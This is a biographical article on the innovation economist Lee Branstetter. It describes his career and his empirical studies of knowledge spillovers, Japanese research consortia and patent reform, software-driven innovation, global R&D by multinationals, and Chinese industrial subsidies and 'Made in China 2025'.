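# Lee Branstetter: career, research and public views of an innovation economist

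## Education and early research on Japan, to 2006

Lee Branstetter is the James M. Walton Professor of Economics and Public Policy at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He studies how new technology arises and how it spreads between firms and countries, mainly in Japan, China and the United States.

Branstetter earned a BA at Northwestern University in 1991 and a PhD in economics at Harvard in 1996, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Lee Branstetter, Ph.D*. He graduated from Northwestern with honours in economics and in the Mathematical Methods in the Social Sciences programme, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Lee Branstetter*. Before 2006 he taught at Dartmouth College, the University of California, Davis, and Columbia Business School. He directed the East Asian Studies Program at Davis. At Columbia he was the Daniel J. Stanton Associate Professor of Business and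 director of the International Business Program, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Lee Branstetter*. Carnegie Mellon University lists teaching prizes he won at Davis in 2000 and at Columbia in 2002.

Most of his work in these years concerns research and development (R&D), meaning spending and work aimed at new knowledge, products or processes. He focuses particularly on knowledge spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research gives to other firms that did not pay for it. Economists cannot observe spillovers directly, so they look for indirect evidence. A patent citation, which is a patent's reference to an earlier patent or paper, hints at where an idea came from. Total factor productivity, or output relative to the combined amount of labour, capital and other inputs, may rise when a firm learns from others. One way knowledge might cross a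 border is through foreign direct investment, which gives a firm ownership and control of a business in another country.

Several of the studies also use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. If patenting rises by 12 percent among firms in a government programme and by 7 percent among similar firms outside it, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points.

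### Do spillovers stay within a country?

The answer matters a lot for trade policy. If firms learn mainly from other firms in their own country, a nation with a head start in a research-heavy industry keeps extending its lead, and even a temporary subsidy can have lasting effects on which countries make which goods. If knowledge crosses borders freely, foreign rivals benefit from it too and the lead shrinks. Many theoretical models simply assumed the first case.

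Branstetter tested that assumption in *Are Knowledge Spillovers International or Intranational in Scope?* (2001), which he first circulated in 1996, the year he received his doctorate. He used data that followed the same U.S. and Japanese firms over several years to estimate how much research by other firms, at home and abroad, raised a firm's innovation and productivity.

A chip maker presumably learns more from another chip maker than from a brewery, so the method has to allow for how close two firms are in their technology. Branstetter used a measure that the economist Adam Jaffe had introduced in 1986. Write F for the list of a firm's patent counts in each technical field. The closeness of firms i and j is then

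Tᵢⱼ = Fᵢ·Fⱼ / √((Fᵢ·Fᵢ)(Fⱼ·Fⱼ))

The result is 1 if two firms spread their patents over the fields in the same proportions and 0 if they have no field in common. He used the same measure in his later work on Japan.

He found that spillovers run primarily within countries, which supported the theorists' assumption. A weakness of the method is that when a field becomes promising, all the firms in it may do more research and get better results at the same time, which can be mistaken for learning from one another. *Reconsidering the Effects of Intranational and International R&D Spillovers on Productivity Growth*, which also uses data on Japanese firms, finds much stronger international spillovers than domestic ones. That study began with the question of why many firms achieve high productivity growth with no R&D of their own, and such firms may well learn in other ways than firms with large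 laboratories do.

### Government-backed research consortia

A firm has less reason to pay for research if the results leak to rivals. One possible remedy is a research consortium, in which several firms do research jointly and share the results, so that more of the benefit goes to the firms that pay for it. Japan's government had organised and subsidised such consortia for decades. Governments in Europe and North America copied the idea, largely because they believed it had worked in Japan, although hardly anyone had measured whether it had.

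Branstetter studied Japanese research consortia with Mariko Sakakibara, a management scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), they found that firms that often took part spent more on research and also got more out of it. They attributed part of the gain to greater spillovers inside the consortia. The article appeared in the *Journal of Industrial Economics* in 1998.

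Their second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), looked more closely at how participants compared with outsiders and at how the consortia were designed. They assembled a nearly complete list of the company-to-company projects that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, with usable firm data for about 145 of them. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each project's goals to patent classes. The two economists could then count a firm's patents before, during and after a project in the technologies it was meant to advance.

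Firms with strong laboratories are the ones that join consortia, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of joining. Branstetter and Sakakibara therefore compared members with broadly similar non-members, and estimated one path of patenting common to both groups and a second path for members alone. By this estimate, members patented about 63 percent more than the common path in the year a consortium began. The gap shrank to about 14 percent eight years later, by which time it was no longer statistically significant, and then rose to about 86 percent in the ninth year.

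A plausible explanation for the dip is that firms held back useful discoveries until the project closed. Before 1990 the government generally required that the consortium itself own any patents from the joint research, and half of the consortia closed between their fourth and eighth year. Firms may also have needed those years to build what they had learned into their own programmes. The large gap in the opening year looks more like selection than an effect of the joint research, which had barely started.

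A stricter version of the comparison supports this. Branstetter and Sakakibara came closest to a true difference-in-differences when they allowed each firm in each consortium its own permanent level of patenting. The advantage of membership, measured by U.S. patents, then fell to a modest level of around 5 percent, but it persisted and was still statistically significant.

Theory predicted that consortium members would gain more when they had much to learn from each other, and less when they competed in the same markets, because competition passes the gains on to customers and weakens the incentive to do the research. The first prediction held up well. Because many firms belonged to several consortia, the two economists could compare the same firm's results across them, and they found that firms patented more where their partners were technologically close to them. This held even after they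 controlled for everything common to a whole consortium. The estimated effect of market rivalry was negative, as expected, in most versions of the analysis, but it weakened in the most demanding ones.

Consortia that concentrated on basic research also did better in a smaller sample, for which Sakakibara had surveyed the firms' research managers. The size of the budget seemed to matter little. Branstetter and Sakakibara took this as a sign that design matters more than money, but they acknowledged that poor budget data might explain the result. They knew only each consortium's total budget and had to assume that the members shared it equally each year. They also knew from interviews that firms often ran parallel projects of their own when a technology looked commercially promising, but they had no data on that spending.

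### The 1988 patent reform

Patents address the same problem by giving inventors a temporary monopoly, which costs consumers something now but is meant to encourage more research. In the 1980s and 1990s, American negotiators pressed other countries to strengthen their patent laws. Part of the public case was that this would bring everyone more innovation, though there was very little evidence on whether it would.

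Until 1988 a Japanese patent covered essentially one claim, the statement that defines what the inventor owns. An American patent on a new material might cover any mixture with 10 to 50 percent of some ingredient, but a Japanese patent covered only the percentage the inventor had actually used. Critics called it the sashimi system because it sliced inventions so thinly. For example, Fusion Systems, a small American company, had filed 20 Japanese patents on its microwave lamp by 1983. Mitsubishi Electric filed 139 in closely related technologies, claiming variations that Fusion's patents did not cover.

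The reform, which took effect in January 1988, let an applicant put many claims into one patent and cover related inventions together. For medicines, it also restored up to five years of patent life lost to safety testing.

Sakakibara and Branstetter, in *Do stronger patents induce more innovation?* (2001), treated the Japanese patent reform as close to a natural experiment. Pressure for the reform came mainly from the United States and other trading partners, not from the big Japanese patent holders, so it was unlikely that firms had secured the law because they were already planning more research. Japanese firms also patented heavily in the United States, where patent law did not change in any major way at the time, so their American patents offered a measure of innovation that the reform had not distorted.

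The reform let firms replace several narrow patents with one broad one, which cut costs. The two economists calculated that protection for an average invention of 1993 was about 69 percent cheaper under the new rules. Officials and the heads of corporate patent departments told them that the protection itself had also widened. Under the old system, examiners often refused a patent that was too close to an earlier one, even one held by the same firm, and this left a gap in protection around every invention. Firms could now cover that gap with extra claims.

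For 307 listed manufacturers over the years 1981 to 1994, Sakakibara and Branstetter estimated

log R&Dᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Qᵢₜ + β₂ log salesᵢₜ + γₜ + θᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here Q is a stock-market measure of a firm's investment opportunities, θ stands for each firm's permanent traits, and γ is a separate effect for each year. If the reform had spurred research, γ should have jumped around 1988. Instead it rose steeply from 1982 to 1987, fell slightly in 1988 and 1989, and did not rise again until 1990. The firms that had patented most before the reform, and so had most to gain, raised their R&D by less than the others did. R&D also did not increase significantly among 26 drug companies, which gained longer patents as well as broader ones.

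Firms responded to the new law by putting more claims in each Japanese patent application, and the average rose from 1.21 in 1987 to 3.77 in 1993. Innovative output appears to rise when weighted by claims, but that measure is suspect because the reform changed what a claim was for. Japanese firms' patenting in the United States did not speed up around 1988, and later inventors cited the newer patents no more often than the older ones.

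Interviews suggested that the way companies were organised explained why they rewrote their patents but did not change their research. Many used outside agents to draft their patents (one company did so for more than 90 percent), and patent departments often had little contact with laboratories. Sakakibara (2001), in *U.S.-Japan patent systems*, pointed to the same weak connection and also to firms' use of patents for strategic and defensive purposes.

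A weakness of the design is that the law changed for every firm at once, leaving no unaffected Japanese firms for comparison. The year effects therefore include anything else that happened around 1988. Sakakibara and Branstetter replied that the obvious candidates, such as the asset-price bubble and the rise of the yen, should have increased R&D, which makes their estimate an upper bound. This is persuasive about those factors, but it cannot rule out an unknown one that reduced research. The result also depends somewhat on the date assigned to the reform. When they placed it in 1987, its estimated effect became positive and significant. But the same thing happened when they placed it in 1985, before firms could plausibly have anticipated the law, so the positive estimate probably reflects the research boom already under way.

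The main objection to generalizing from the study is that Japan was a rich country with a working patent system, and its reform made each patent broader. Introducing patents where inventors had no protection is a much larger change, and firms there might respond quite differently. Sakakibara and Branstetter themselves warned against extending the result to other countries or other reforms, and added that failing to find an effect does not prove that there was none. In 2006 Branstetter returned to stronger patent rights in a study of how US multinationals transfer technology.

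### Japanese investment in the United States

The last of the Japan studies returns to the question of whether knowledge crosses national borders. If knowledge tends to stay where firms create it, a firm that wants foreign knowledge might benefit from setting up abroad. Branstetter (2004), in *Is Foreign Direct Investment a Channel of Knowledge Spillovers?*, tested this with data on 189 Japanese manufacturers from 1980 to 1997, when many of them went from almost no American operations to a substantial presence. The *Journal of International Economics* published the study in 2006.

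Earlier researchers had mostly looked for higher productivity in local firms after foreign firms entered. Branstetter distrusted that approach because the usual productivity measures are based on revenue. A foreign entrant can teach local firms something while also taking away their profits, so measured productivity may not show what they learned. He instead counted how often a Japanese firm's new patents cited American inventions and how often American inventors cited that firm's patents. He then tested whether these counts rose as the same firm added American subsidiaries, controlling for its patenting, its R&D and its technological closeness to American inventors.

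They did, but the kind of subsidiary made a difference:

| One more US subsidiary of this kind | Change in the Japanese firm's citations to American inventions | Change in American citations to the Japanese firm |
|---|---|---|
| Research or product development site | about +1.6% | about +1.5% |
| New factory, sales or other non-research operation | no clear effect | about +2.4% |
| Acquired American company | no clear effect | no clear effect |

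The pattern makes sense because Japanese companies often opened American laboratories to follow American research. They tended to build new plants where they were already ahead, so local firms had more to learn than the Japanese did. Acquisitions disappointed the buyers, and Japanese managers told Branstetter this was because the American employees who had the knowledge often left soon after the sale. The effect of each site is small, but one firm had 18 research sites by the end of the period, and at 1.6 percent each that comes to about a third more citations a year.

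Firms with better technology might both build more plants and attract more citations, so Branstetter repeated the analysis over shorter periods of five to eight years. Japanese researchers in that era usually stayed with one employer for life, so the quality of a firm's research team could not have changed much in that time. The results were similar, and they also held, with somewhat smaller effects, when he accounted for formal technology alliances with American firms.

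The evidence is also limited because Branstetter could count subsidiaries but not weight them by size, and he had no figures on firms' exports to the United States, which might carry knowledge too. Patent lawyers and examiners add some citations that don't reflect what the inventor knew. A company that builds a laboratory to learn from its neighbours has paid for at least part of what it learns, so Branstetter conceded that only some of the knowledge flowing back to Japan is a spillover in the strict sense.

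## Carnegie Mellon, the White House and studies of patents and software, 2006 to 2016

Branstetter left Columbia for Carnegie Mellon in 2006. He joined Heinz College, the university's school of public policy and information systems, as a tenured associate professor and also has a joint appointment in the Department of Social and Decision Sciences, according to the university. He now holds the James M. Walton chair at Heinz.

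He is a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation that circulates much American economic research before journals publish it. From 2013 to 2024 he was a nonresident senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank that published his briefs on productivity and gig work. His Heinz College biography still lists the fellowship as current, but his biography at Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Strategy & Technology gives 2024 as its last year. He has also consulted for the World Bank, the OECD and the US Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program.

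### At the Council of Economic Advisers

In 2011 and 2012 Branstetter was Senior Economist for International Trade and Investment at the Council of Economic Advisers, the small White House office that gives the president economic advice. Congress created the council in 1946, hoping to prevent another depression. According to its own 2016 history, the council has no regulatory authority and few fixed duties beyond helping to prepare the annual Economic Report of the President. Its influence therefore depends mostly on whether the president and other senior officials find its analysis useful.

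The president appoints the Council's three members, one of whom is the chair. The chair reports directly to the president and takes part in cabinet-level discussions of economic policy. Everyone other than the three members is staff, including professors on leave from their universities and career economists on loan from other agencies. Branstetter was one of the staff's senior economists, who each supply analysis in their own field.

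Branstetter's university biographies give his title and dates but not his assignments, so it is unclear which of the trade matters of those years he worked on. Congress approved free trade agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama in October 2011. The administration was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific Rim countries, and in 2012 it challenged China's limits on rare earth exports at the World Trade Organization.

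### Stronger patents abroad

Japan's patent reform had produced little or no extra research, but the international debate over patents was mostly about poorer countries. In 1995 the TRIPS agreement committed members of the World Trade Organization to minimum standards of intellectual property rights. Critics feared that local firms could no longer learn by imitating foreign products. Supporters replied that multinationals would bring in better technology once they had less reason to fear copying.

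In *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (2006), Branstetter, Raymond Fisman, an economist at Columbia, and C. Fritz Foley of Harvard Business School tested supporters' claim that stronger rights increase technology transfer. They identified 16 countries that had substantially strengthened their patent laws between 1986 and 1997, including Spain, Taiwan, Brazil and the Philippines. They used confidential government surveys to follow the foreign affiliates of American companies before and after each reform.

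American tax law requires these affiliates to pay their parent companies for the technology they use, so the payments give economists a rare direct record of technology moving across borders. After reform, royalty payments rose by more than 30 percent among affiliates whose parents had previously made heavy use of US patents and so had the most to gain from better protection.

The affiliates also spent more on R&D. Affiliates in developing countries mostly do R&D to adapt the parent's technology to local conditions, so the increase suggests that they had new technology, and that the higher royalties were not simply the parents charging more for the same technology. This check is reasonable but weak, because the surveys collected R&D figures every year only from 1989, after several of the reforms.

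Even if multinationals respond in this way, the host country might still lose. In a well-known 1993 model, the trade economist Elhanan Helpman found that stronger intellectual property protection in poorer countries never benefits them, because they lose cheap imitations and pay higher prices. In later models, companies can move production to wherever wages are lower, and the new factories can more than make up for the lost imitation, but only if enough production moves.

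Branstetter, Fisman and colleagues (2010), in *Does Intellectual Property Rights Reform Spur Industrial Development?*, set out to measure whether they do. Kamal Saggi, a trade theorist at Vanderbilt University, joined the original three, and the *Journal of International Economics* published the study in 2011. It uses the same 16 reforms and a difference-in-differences design. In simplified form, the equation for an affiliate i in country j is

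log assetsᵢₜ = θᵢ + γₜ + τⱼt + controls + βRⱼₜ + δ(Rⱼₜ × Techᵢ) + εᵢₜ

As before, θ and γ are the permanent traits and year effects, and τ is the country's own steady trend. R equals 1 from the year of reform onwards. Tech equals 1 if the parent was already earning a lot from licensing technology to affiliates in other countries, meaning at least as much as the parent of the median affiliate. So β is the change for affiliates of less technology-heavy companies, and β + δ is the change for the rest. The four economists ran the same equation for other measures of activity:

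| Change after patent reform | Parent transferred less technology abroad | Parent transferred more technology abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | about +11% | about +20% |
| Property, plant and equipment | no clear change | about +21% |
| Total pay of employees | about +12% | about +20% |
| Royalties, as a share of sales | −0.13 percentage points | +0.27 percentage points |
| R&D, as a share of sales | no clear change | +0.04 percentage points |

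Sales rose too, by about 18 percent, but the study puts little weight on that figure because a company with stronger patents may charge higher prices without producing more.

Branstetter and colleagues studied the whole economy using United Nations data on industrial value added, which cover local firms as well as multinationals. Value added rose after reform, and by nearly 20 percent in technology-intensive industries. They also counted the products that the United States imported from a country for the first time, using a classification detailed enough to approximate individual goods. That count rose by about 28 percent. Both measures should have fallen if the loss of imitation had outweighed the new investment.

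The value-added data miss informal workshops, where much of the copying may have happened, and higher prices could account for part of the rise. A country may also make a product for years before it exports it to America. None of the three measures shows whether consumers in these countries were better off, since they may have paid more for medicines and other patented goods.

Timing is a larger concern. All 16 countries eventually reformed, so the estimates come from comparing countries that had already changed their laws with countries that had not yet done so. Many of them were opening up to foreign business in other ways during the same years. The study controls for taxes, trade openness and restrictions on foreign investment. Among affiliates of the technology-heavy companies, assets showed no upward trend before the reforms and began to rise only afterwards. A general opening should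 also have drawn in all kinds of multinationals, but the technology-heavy ones expanded most. Patents are therefore a likely cause, although a broader liberalisation might have favoured the same companies.

These results are compatible with the weak response to Japan's 1988 reform, partly because the studies measured different things. The Japanese study measured whether domestic firms did more research, while the later studies measured where American firms were willing to use technology they already had. A company can send an existing design to a foreign factory fairly quickly and cheaply once it trusts the local courts. Inventing something new takes years of spending, and a stronger patent in one country adds only part of the return, particularly for firms that already sell and patent around the world. Most of the 16 reforms also went further than Japan's broadening of claims, often extending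 patents to new kinds of product, lengthening their terms and improving enforcement. Japan is one of the 16 countries, with its reform dated to 1987, and the main results hold with or without it.

The two sets of findings are consistent. They suggest that patent reform attracts foreign technology and production, but supporters of stronger patents can't conclude from them that it also makes a country more inventive.

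### Early generic drugs

With Chirantan Chatterjee and Matthew J. Higgins, Branstetter also studied the opposite case, in which a company loses its monopoly early. The US Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 allows a generic drug maker to apply to sell a copy of a medicine before the patents run out. The generic maker argues that the patents are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them, which is known as a Paragraph IV challenge. If it wins, the price usually falls years earlier than it otherwise would.

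Patients and insurers gain from this, and the original manufacturer loses profits. An article on regulation and welfare in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2016 compares these gains and losses, but only for drugs that already exist. Companies that expect shorter monopolies may start fewer new projects, and patients would then have fewer new treatments much later. Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins took up this question in a study of early-stage drug development, published in *Research Policy* in 2022, according to *Lee G. Branstetter*, RePEc's list of his publications.

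Assessing early generic entry requires estimating both the gains to consumers and the innovation lost. The gains are easier to calculate because prices and sales are on record, whereas estimating lost innovation means working out what companies would otherwise have tried to develop.

### Software and the decline of Japan's IT industry

The American information technology (IT) industry pulled ahead of Japan's in the 1990s, although many observers in the late 1980s had expected Japanese firms to overtake American ones. In *Going Soft* (2013), Branstetter and his coauthors, the Duke University economist Ashish Arora and Matej Drev of Carnegie Mellon, traced much of this reversal to the growing role of software in inventing hardware.

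They first needed evidence that the shift had happened. They used patent citations, with a model in which the chance that a patent from year t cites one from year T is

Pr = α · exp(−β₁(t − T)) · (1 − exp(−β₂(t − T)))

The middle factor shrinks as the older invention becomes obsolete, and the last factor grows as news of it spreads. The remaining factor, α, shows how strongly one type of patent draws on another, after allowing for the number of patents available to cite. By this measure, a hardware patent granted in 2003 was almost 3.2 times more likely to cite software than one granted in 1990. Japanese inventors cited software much less than others.

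The three economists then compared 133 American and 77 Japanese listed firms from 1983 to 2004. Per dollar of R&D, the Japanese firms produced about 70 percent more patents than the American firms from 1983 to 1988, but about 20 percent fewer from 2000 to 2004. The reversal occurred in semiconductors and computer hardware, which had come to depend heavily on software. In electronics, which used the least software, Japanese firms started behind and caught up.

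Stock market valuations support the same conclusion. From the mid-to-late 1990s, investors valued American firms' R&D more highly, but not Japanese firms'. When Arora and colleagues accounted for how much each firm relied on software, the gap disappeared, and in some periods reversed.

The difference between sectors helps to rule out some other explanations. The collapse of Japan's asset-price bubble and the strong yen affected the whole industry, and the yen should have hurt electronics most, but Japan's position improved there. The pattern also remained when the economists removed American firms that had gone public in the venture capital boom, companies that owned a major technology standard, and patents that built on university research. Changes in American law made software easier to patent during this period, which could have made American firms look better than they were, but a count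 without software patents gave similar results.

### Too few engineers or poor management?

Arora, Branstetter and Drev thought a shortage of software engineers was a more likely reason for Japanese firms' failure to switch to software than managers with careers in hardware not seeing the change coming. They estimated that in 1995 about 68 percent more new IT workers entered the American labour market, from universities and from abroad, than entered Japan's. By 2001 nearly three times as many did. The gap widened mostly because of H-1B visas, which allow American employers to hire skilled foreigners temporarily. The data for Japan are rough, but the economists used a generous assumption for Japan, counting half of all newly admitted foreign engineers, researchers and transferred staff as IT workers.

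They tested the two explanations by looking at where Japanese firms did their research. Multinationals tend to take their management habits abroad, so managers who overlook software at home should overlook it elsewhere too. A shortage of engineers at home should instead lead firms to do more software work where engineers are plentiful. Software made up 6 percent of the patents Japanese firms produced in Japan, but 24 percent of those they produced in the United States. The share for American firms at home was about 17 percent.

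Branstetter, Drev and Kwon (2015), in *Get With the Program*, extended the question to cars, aerospace and defence, medical devices and pharmaceuticals. *Management Science* published a version in 2019. The 2015 paper follows 231 firms from 17 countries between 1981 and 2005, when software grew from 3.5 percent to 18 percent of their patents. Between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, the more software-intensive half of the firms gained 14 percent on the other half in patents per dollar of R&D. By 2001 to 2005, the gain had reached 22 percent. Counting patent claims or later citations gave similar results, so these firms do not seem to have produced more patents by lowering patent quality.

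This comparison is less convincing than the one between countries. The main analysis sorts firms by their software use over the whole period, so a firm that did well for other reasons and moved into software later would count as software-intensive from the start. Branstetter and colleagues got similar results when they let the measure change over time, and found no sign that firm size explained the gap. But better-run companies may both adopt software sooner and get more out of their research.

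The geographical pattern appeared again. Software made up about 6 percent of European firms' patents from work done at home and about 19 percent of those from work done abroad, mainly in the United States. For American firms' work at home, the share was 13 percent.

The evidence that location matters is strong, but it does not show that managers were blameless. Japanese IT firms did relatively little research abroad in these years, although they were able to do software work in their American laboratories. The German car parts maker Bosch faced a similar shortage of software engineers at home and did much more abroad, according to managers whom Branstetter, Drev and Kwon interviewed at its Pittsburgh laboratory. In the early 1990s its fuel injection business had about 150 software engineers among some 7,000 research staff. By the mid-2000s it had about 5,000 among 11,000, and by 2011 it employed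 4,500 in India alone. A shortage at home clearly made the shift to software harder, but a company that recognised the problem early enough could hire engineers abroad.

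## Global research by multinationals and Chinese industrial policy, 2017 to 2026

Branstetter wrote about China long before its subsidies became a main subject of his research. RePEc lists a 2002 article with the trade economist Robert Feenstra on the politics of China's trade and foreign direct investment, and a 2006 paper with Nicholas Lardy on the country's opening to the world economy. In 2007 he and Foley, his coauthor on patent reform, examined common beliefs about American investment in China in a paper that became a book chapter in 2010. In 2017 he, Long Lam and Inês Azevedo judged China's wind industry to be ahead in deployment but behind in innovation, and in 2019 he and four coauthors studied why the country had built too much coal power. Another 2019 study examined how Chinese competition affected employment in Portuguese firms.

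### American research abroad

American technology companies brought foreign software engineers to the United States and also took research to the countries where such engineers lived. Branstetter studied this move abroad with Britta Glennon of the Wharton School and J. Bradford Jensen of Georgetown University.

The three economists combined confidential Commerce Department surveys, which record how much each American company spends on R&D in each country, with US patents, which list every inventor's address. This let them see both where a company paid for research and who took part in the resulting inventions.

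*The Rise of Global Innovation by US Multinationals Poses Risks and Opportunities* (Branstetter, Glennon and Jensen, 2019) found that American multinationals' foreign R&D grew from about $15 billion in 1997 to more than $55 billion in 2015. The companies still did 83 percent of their R&D at home in 2015, down from 92 percent in 1989. Britain, Germany, Japan, France and Canada received 74 percent of the foreign spending in 1989 but only 43 percent in 2014, as China, India and Israel became more important destinations.

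Patent records suggest that multinationals' engineers in China and India could work on advanced products because colleagues in richer countries supplied experience that local firms lacked. Both countries were still fairly poor, and most economists would not expect poor countries to be good places for advanced research. The share of multinationals' US patents with inventors in more than one country rose from under 2 percent in 1980 to over 10 percent in 2014, and these international teams were especially common on patents from China and India. In earlier work with Guangwei Li and Francisco Veloso, Branstetter had found that multinationals' patents from China were better than those of Chinese-owned firms, and at least as good as the same multinationals' patents from home.

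New lines of research in developing countries relied heavily on inventors in the United States at first, and less as local teams gained experience. But this reliance generally stayed above 30 percent on the economists' measure, even in the most mature lines. Branstetter and colleagues concluded that fears of a hollowing out of American innovation may be overstated. The patents show that American laboratories stayed involved, but not how many engineers the companies would have employed at home if they had not gone abroad.

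Branstetter, Glennon and Jensen (2018), in *The IT Revolution and the Globalization of R&D*, argued that companies moved research abroad mainly because innovation had begun to need more software engineers than they could find at home. Software made up about 6 percent of US patents in 1990 and 38 percent in 2014. Software also suits scattered teams, because engineers can write the parts separately for a lead laboratory to combine. The American companies with the most software and IT hardware patents did more of their inventing in emerging markets, though this is only a correlation. Glennon's own research gives more direct support. She found that when the United States tightened its limits on H-1B visas, companies expanded skilled work abroad, especially in the countries many visa holders had come from.

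In *The New Global Invention Machine* (2019), Branstetter, Glennon and Jensen saw global research by multinationals as a possible answer to slow productivity growth in rich countries. Inventors have to master more and more existing knowledge before they can add to it, so each advance takes more people. The paper cited an estimate that a rising share of people doing research accounted for about 1.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in US labour productivity from 1950 to 2007. China was by then awarding more than 1.3 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering a year, against about 250,000 in the United States. If multinationals put more of these graduates to work alongside experienced researchers, productivity might grow faster everywhere.

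This is more a hope than a finding, because productivity growth in rich countries slowed while foreign R&D nearly quadrupled. It might have slowed even more without the increase.

Branstetter and colleagues thought that government policy could easily spoil the opportunity. They warned in 2019 that the Trump administration's tariffs signaled to companies that Washington no longer supported international business. Companies might respond by cutting foreign research or, potentially worse, by separating it from their laboratories at home. They also objected to limits on skilled immigration and cross-border data flows, and to weak intellectual property rights in some developing countries. Tension between the United States and China particularly worried them because both countries were so important to global research. They did not yet have data on how the tariffs had affected research, and expected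 that measuring the effect might take years.

### Taiwanese factories in China

Companies that move production abroad but keep research at home may still innovate less, because engineers learn from the factory floor. In *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?*, Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Taiwanese firms after a policy change made it easier to move production of some goods to China. The firms innovated less in technologies directly related to those goods, and their remaining innovation in those technologies shifted from new products towards better production processes.

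The study first appeared as a working paper in 2021 and then appeared in *Management Science* in March 2026. In the working paper, which concerns electronics firms, Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2021) also found that innovation rose in other parts of a firm's portfolio, particularly in new products. Firms therefore seem to have redirected their research as well as cutting some of it.

The policy varied across goods, so the comparison doesn't depend only on which firms chose to go abroad. But the comparison covers one industry in an economy that shares a language with the country its factories moved to, so American manufacturers might respond differently.

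### Which Chinese firms received subsidies

Foreign governments have long complained that China's subsidies give its companies an unfair advantage. Branstetter pointed out in a 2023 Carnegie Mellon press release, *Chinese government's corporate subsidies have had little effect on firms' productivity*, that hardly anyone had studied many of these claims.

Since 2007 China has required listed companies to disclose the direct subsidies they receive and briefly state their purpose. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) used these disclosures for all non-financial firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Reported subsidies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year over that period. Guangwei Li teaches at ShanghaiTech University, and Mengjia Ren, then at Carnegie Mellon, had also worked on the coal study. The *Journal of Comparative Economics* published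 the article in 2023.

Research assistants sorted 10,000 of the notes by hand, and the economists used these to train BERT, a language model from Google, to sort the rest. The seven groups were R&D and innovation, industrial and equipment upgrading, employment, environmental protection, general business support, other purposes, and unknown. The unknown group was the largest. Firms often left out the details, and managers did not always know them. Many relied on brokers, who found suitable programmes and filled in the applications in return for a share of the money.

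The economists estimated each firm's total factor productivity by fitting this equation separately for each industry:

log salesᵢₜ = α + β log workersᵢₜ + γ log assetsᵢₜ + δ log materialsᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Productivity is the remainder, ε, which is high when a firm sells more than others in its industry would with the same inputs. The economists then tested whether a firm's productivity in one year predicted its subsidies in the next, and whether subsidies predicted its later productivity, R&D and employment. They controlled for each firm's permanent traits and for events that affected all firms in a given year.

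Subsidies tended to go to firms with more assets and higher profits but lower productivity. Past productivity made no clear difference to subsidies for R&D or better equipment. The test controls for permanent differences between firms, so it mainly shows that firms got more money after years when they were less productive than usual. It does not establish that the government prefers inefficient firms. When the economists divided firms by type of owner, the negative link between productivity and subsidies was clear only among foreign-funded firms.

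Firms that received more subsidy money later became slightly less productive. Neither R&D subsidies nor equipment subsidies had a clear effect on productivity, and R&D subsidies did not clearly increase R&D spending. A firm can use a grant for a project it would have paid for anyway and spend its own money on something else. Employment rose slightly in the year of a subsidy, but subsidies predicted slightly lower employment a year later. Branstetter and colleagues suspected that some firms hired people temporarily to qualify.

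These results may mean that subsidies kept workers in inefficient firms, or that officials subsidised firms they expected to struggle, whose productivity would have fallen anyway. For reasons like this, the economists described their analysis as largely descriptive. They also had to measure productivity from revenue, a practice Branstetter had criticised in research on foreign investment. If a subsidised firm cuts its prices to win customers, it looks less productive by this measure even when its factories are improving.

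The findings resemble what economists eventually concluded about Japan. In 1996 Richard Beason and David Weinstein found no relationship between productivity growth in Japanese industries and the government support they received. Branstetter's study of Japanese research consortia was more favourable, finding that members patented somewhat more than similar outsiders. But Chinese firms received money for many purposes, including demolishing chimneys, whereas the Japanese consortia had defined research goals.

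### "Made in China 2025"

In May 2015 the Chinese government announced "Made in China 2025", a plan to move the country from cheap manufacturing to advanced technology. It covered ten industries, including robotics, aerospace, electric vehicles and medicines. The plan aimed to make China independent of foreign suppliers, and early versions set targets for market share. The first Trump administration later cited it to help justify its trade war.

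Beijing never published a list of the firms it was supporting. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, therefore searched companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2018 for the plan's name, and checked that the firms using it expected to benefit. Their main sample has 718 manufacturers that mentioned the plan and 939 that did not. They applied difference-in-differences to the years 2011 to 2018:

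yᵢₜ = θᵢ + γₜ + βPᵢₜ + controls + εᵢₜ

P equals 1 from the year in which a firm first mentions the plan, and is always 0 for the comparison firms. As before, θ and γ are permanent traits and year effects. The coefficient β estimates what the plan changed:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All direct subsidies | −10% | −23% to +7% |
| Innovation subsidies | +20% | +4% to +38% |
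| R&D, as a share of sales | +0.45 percentage points | +0.1 to +0.8 |
| Sales per worker | −3% | −6% to +1% |
| Total factor productivity | +1% | −2% to +5% |
| Profit margin | +3 percentage points | −4 to +11 |

The ranges follow from the study's standard errors. Supported firms received more subsidies for innovation but no more in total, so the plan may have changed the purpose of subsidies more than the amount. The average firm spent about 3.9 percent of its sales on R&D, so an extra 0.45 percentage points is a sizeable increase. The working paper's abstract reports little evidence of higher R&D spending, but Branstetter and Li included the rise in R&D intensity among their findings in a 2023 column.

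The productivity estimates are consistent with a small gain but not a large one. The estimate for total factor productivity may be too low, because the equation holds sales constant and better productivity would partly appear as higher sales. Sales per worker, which doesn't have this problem, did not rise either. The profit figures are too imprecise to show much.

The main analysis showed no clear increase in Chinese or American patents. An alternative method, which leaves out firms that never patented, gives a statistically significant increase of about 26 percent in Chinese invention patents. However, the supported firms' Chinese patenting was already growing faster before they mentioned the plan, and officials seem to have used patents to choose whom to support. That earlier growth could easily account for the 26 percent increase.

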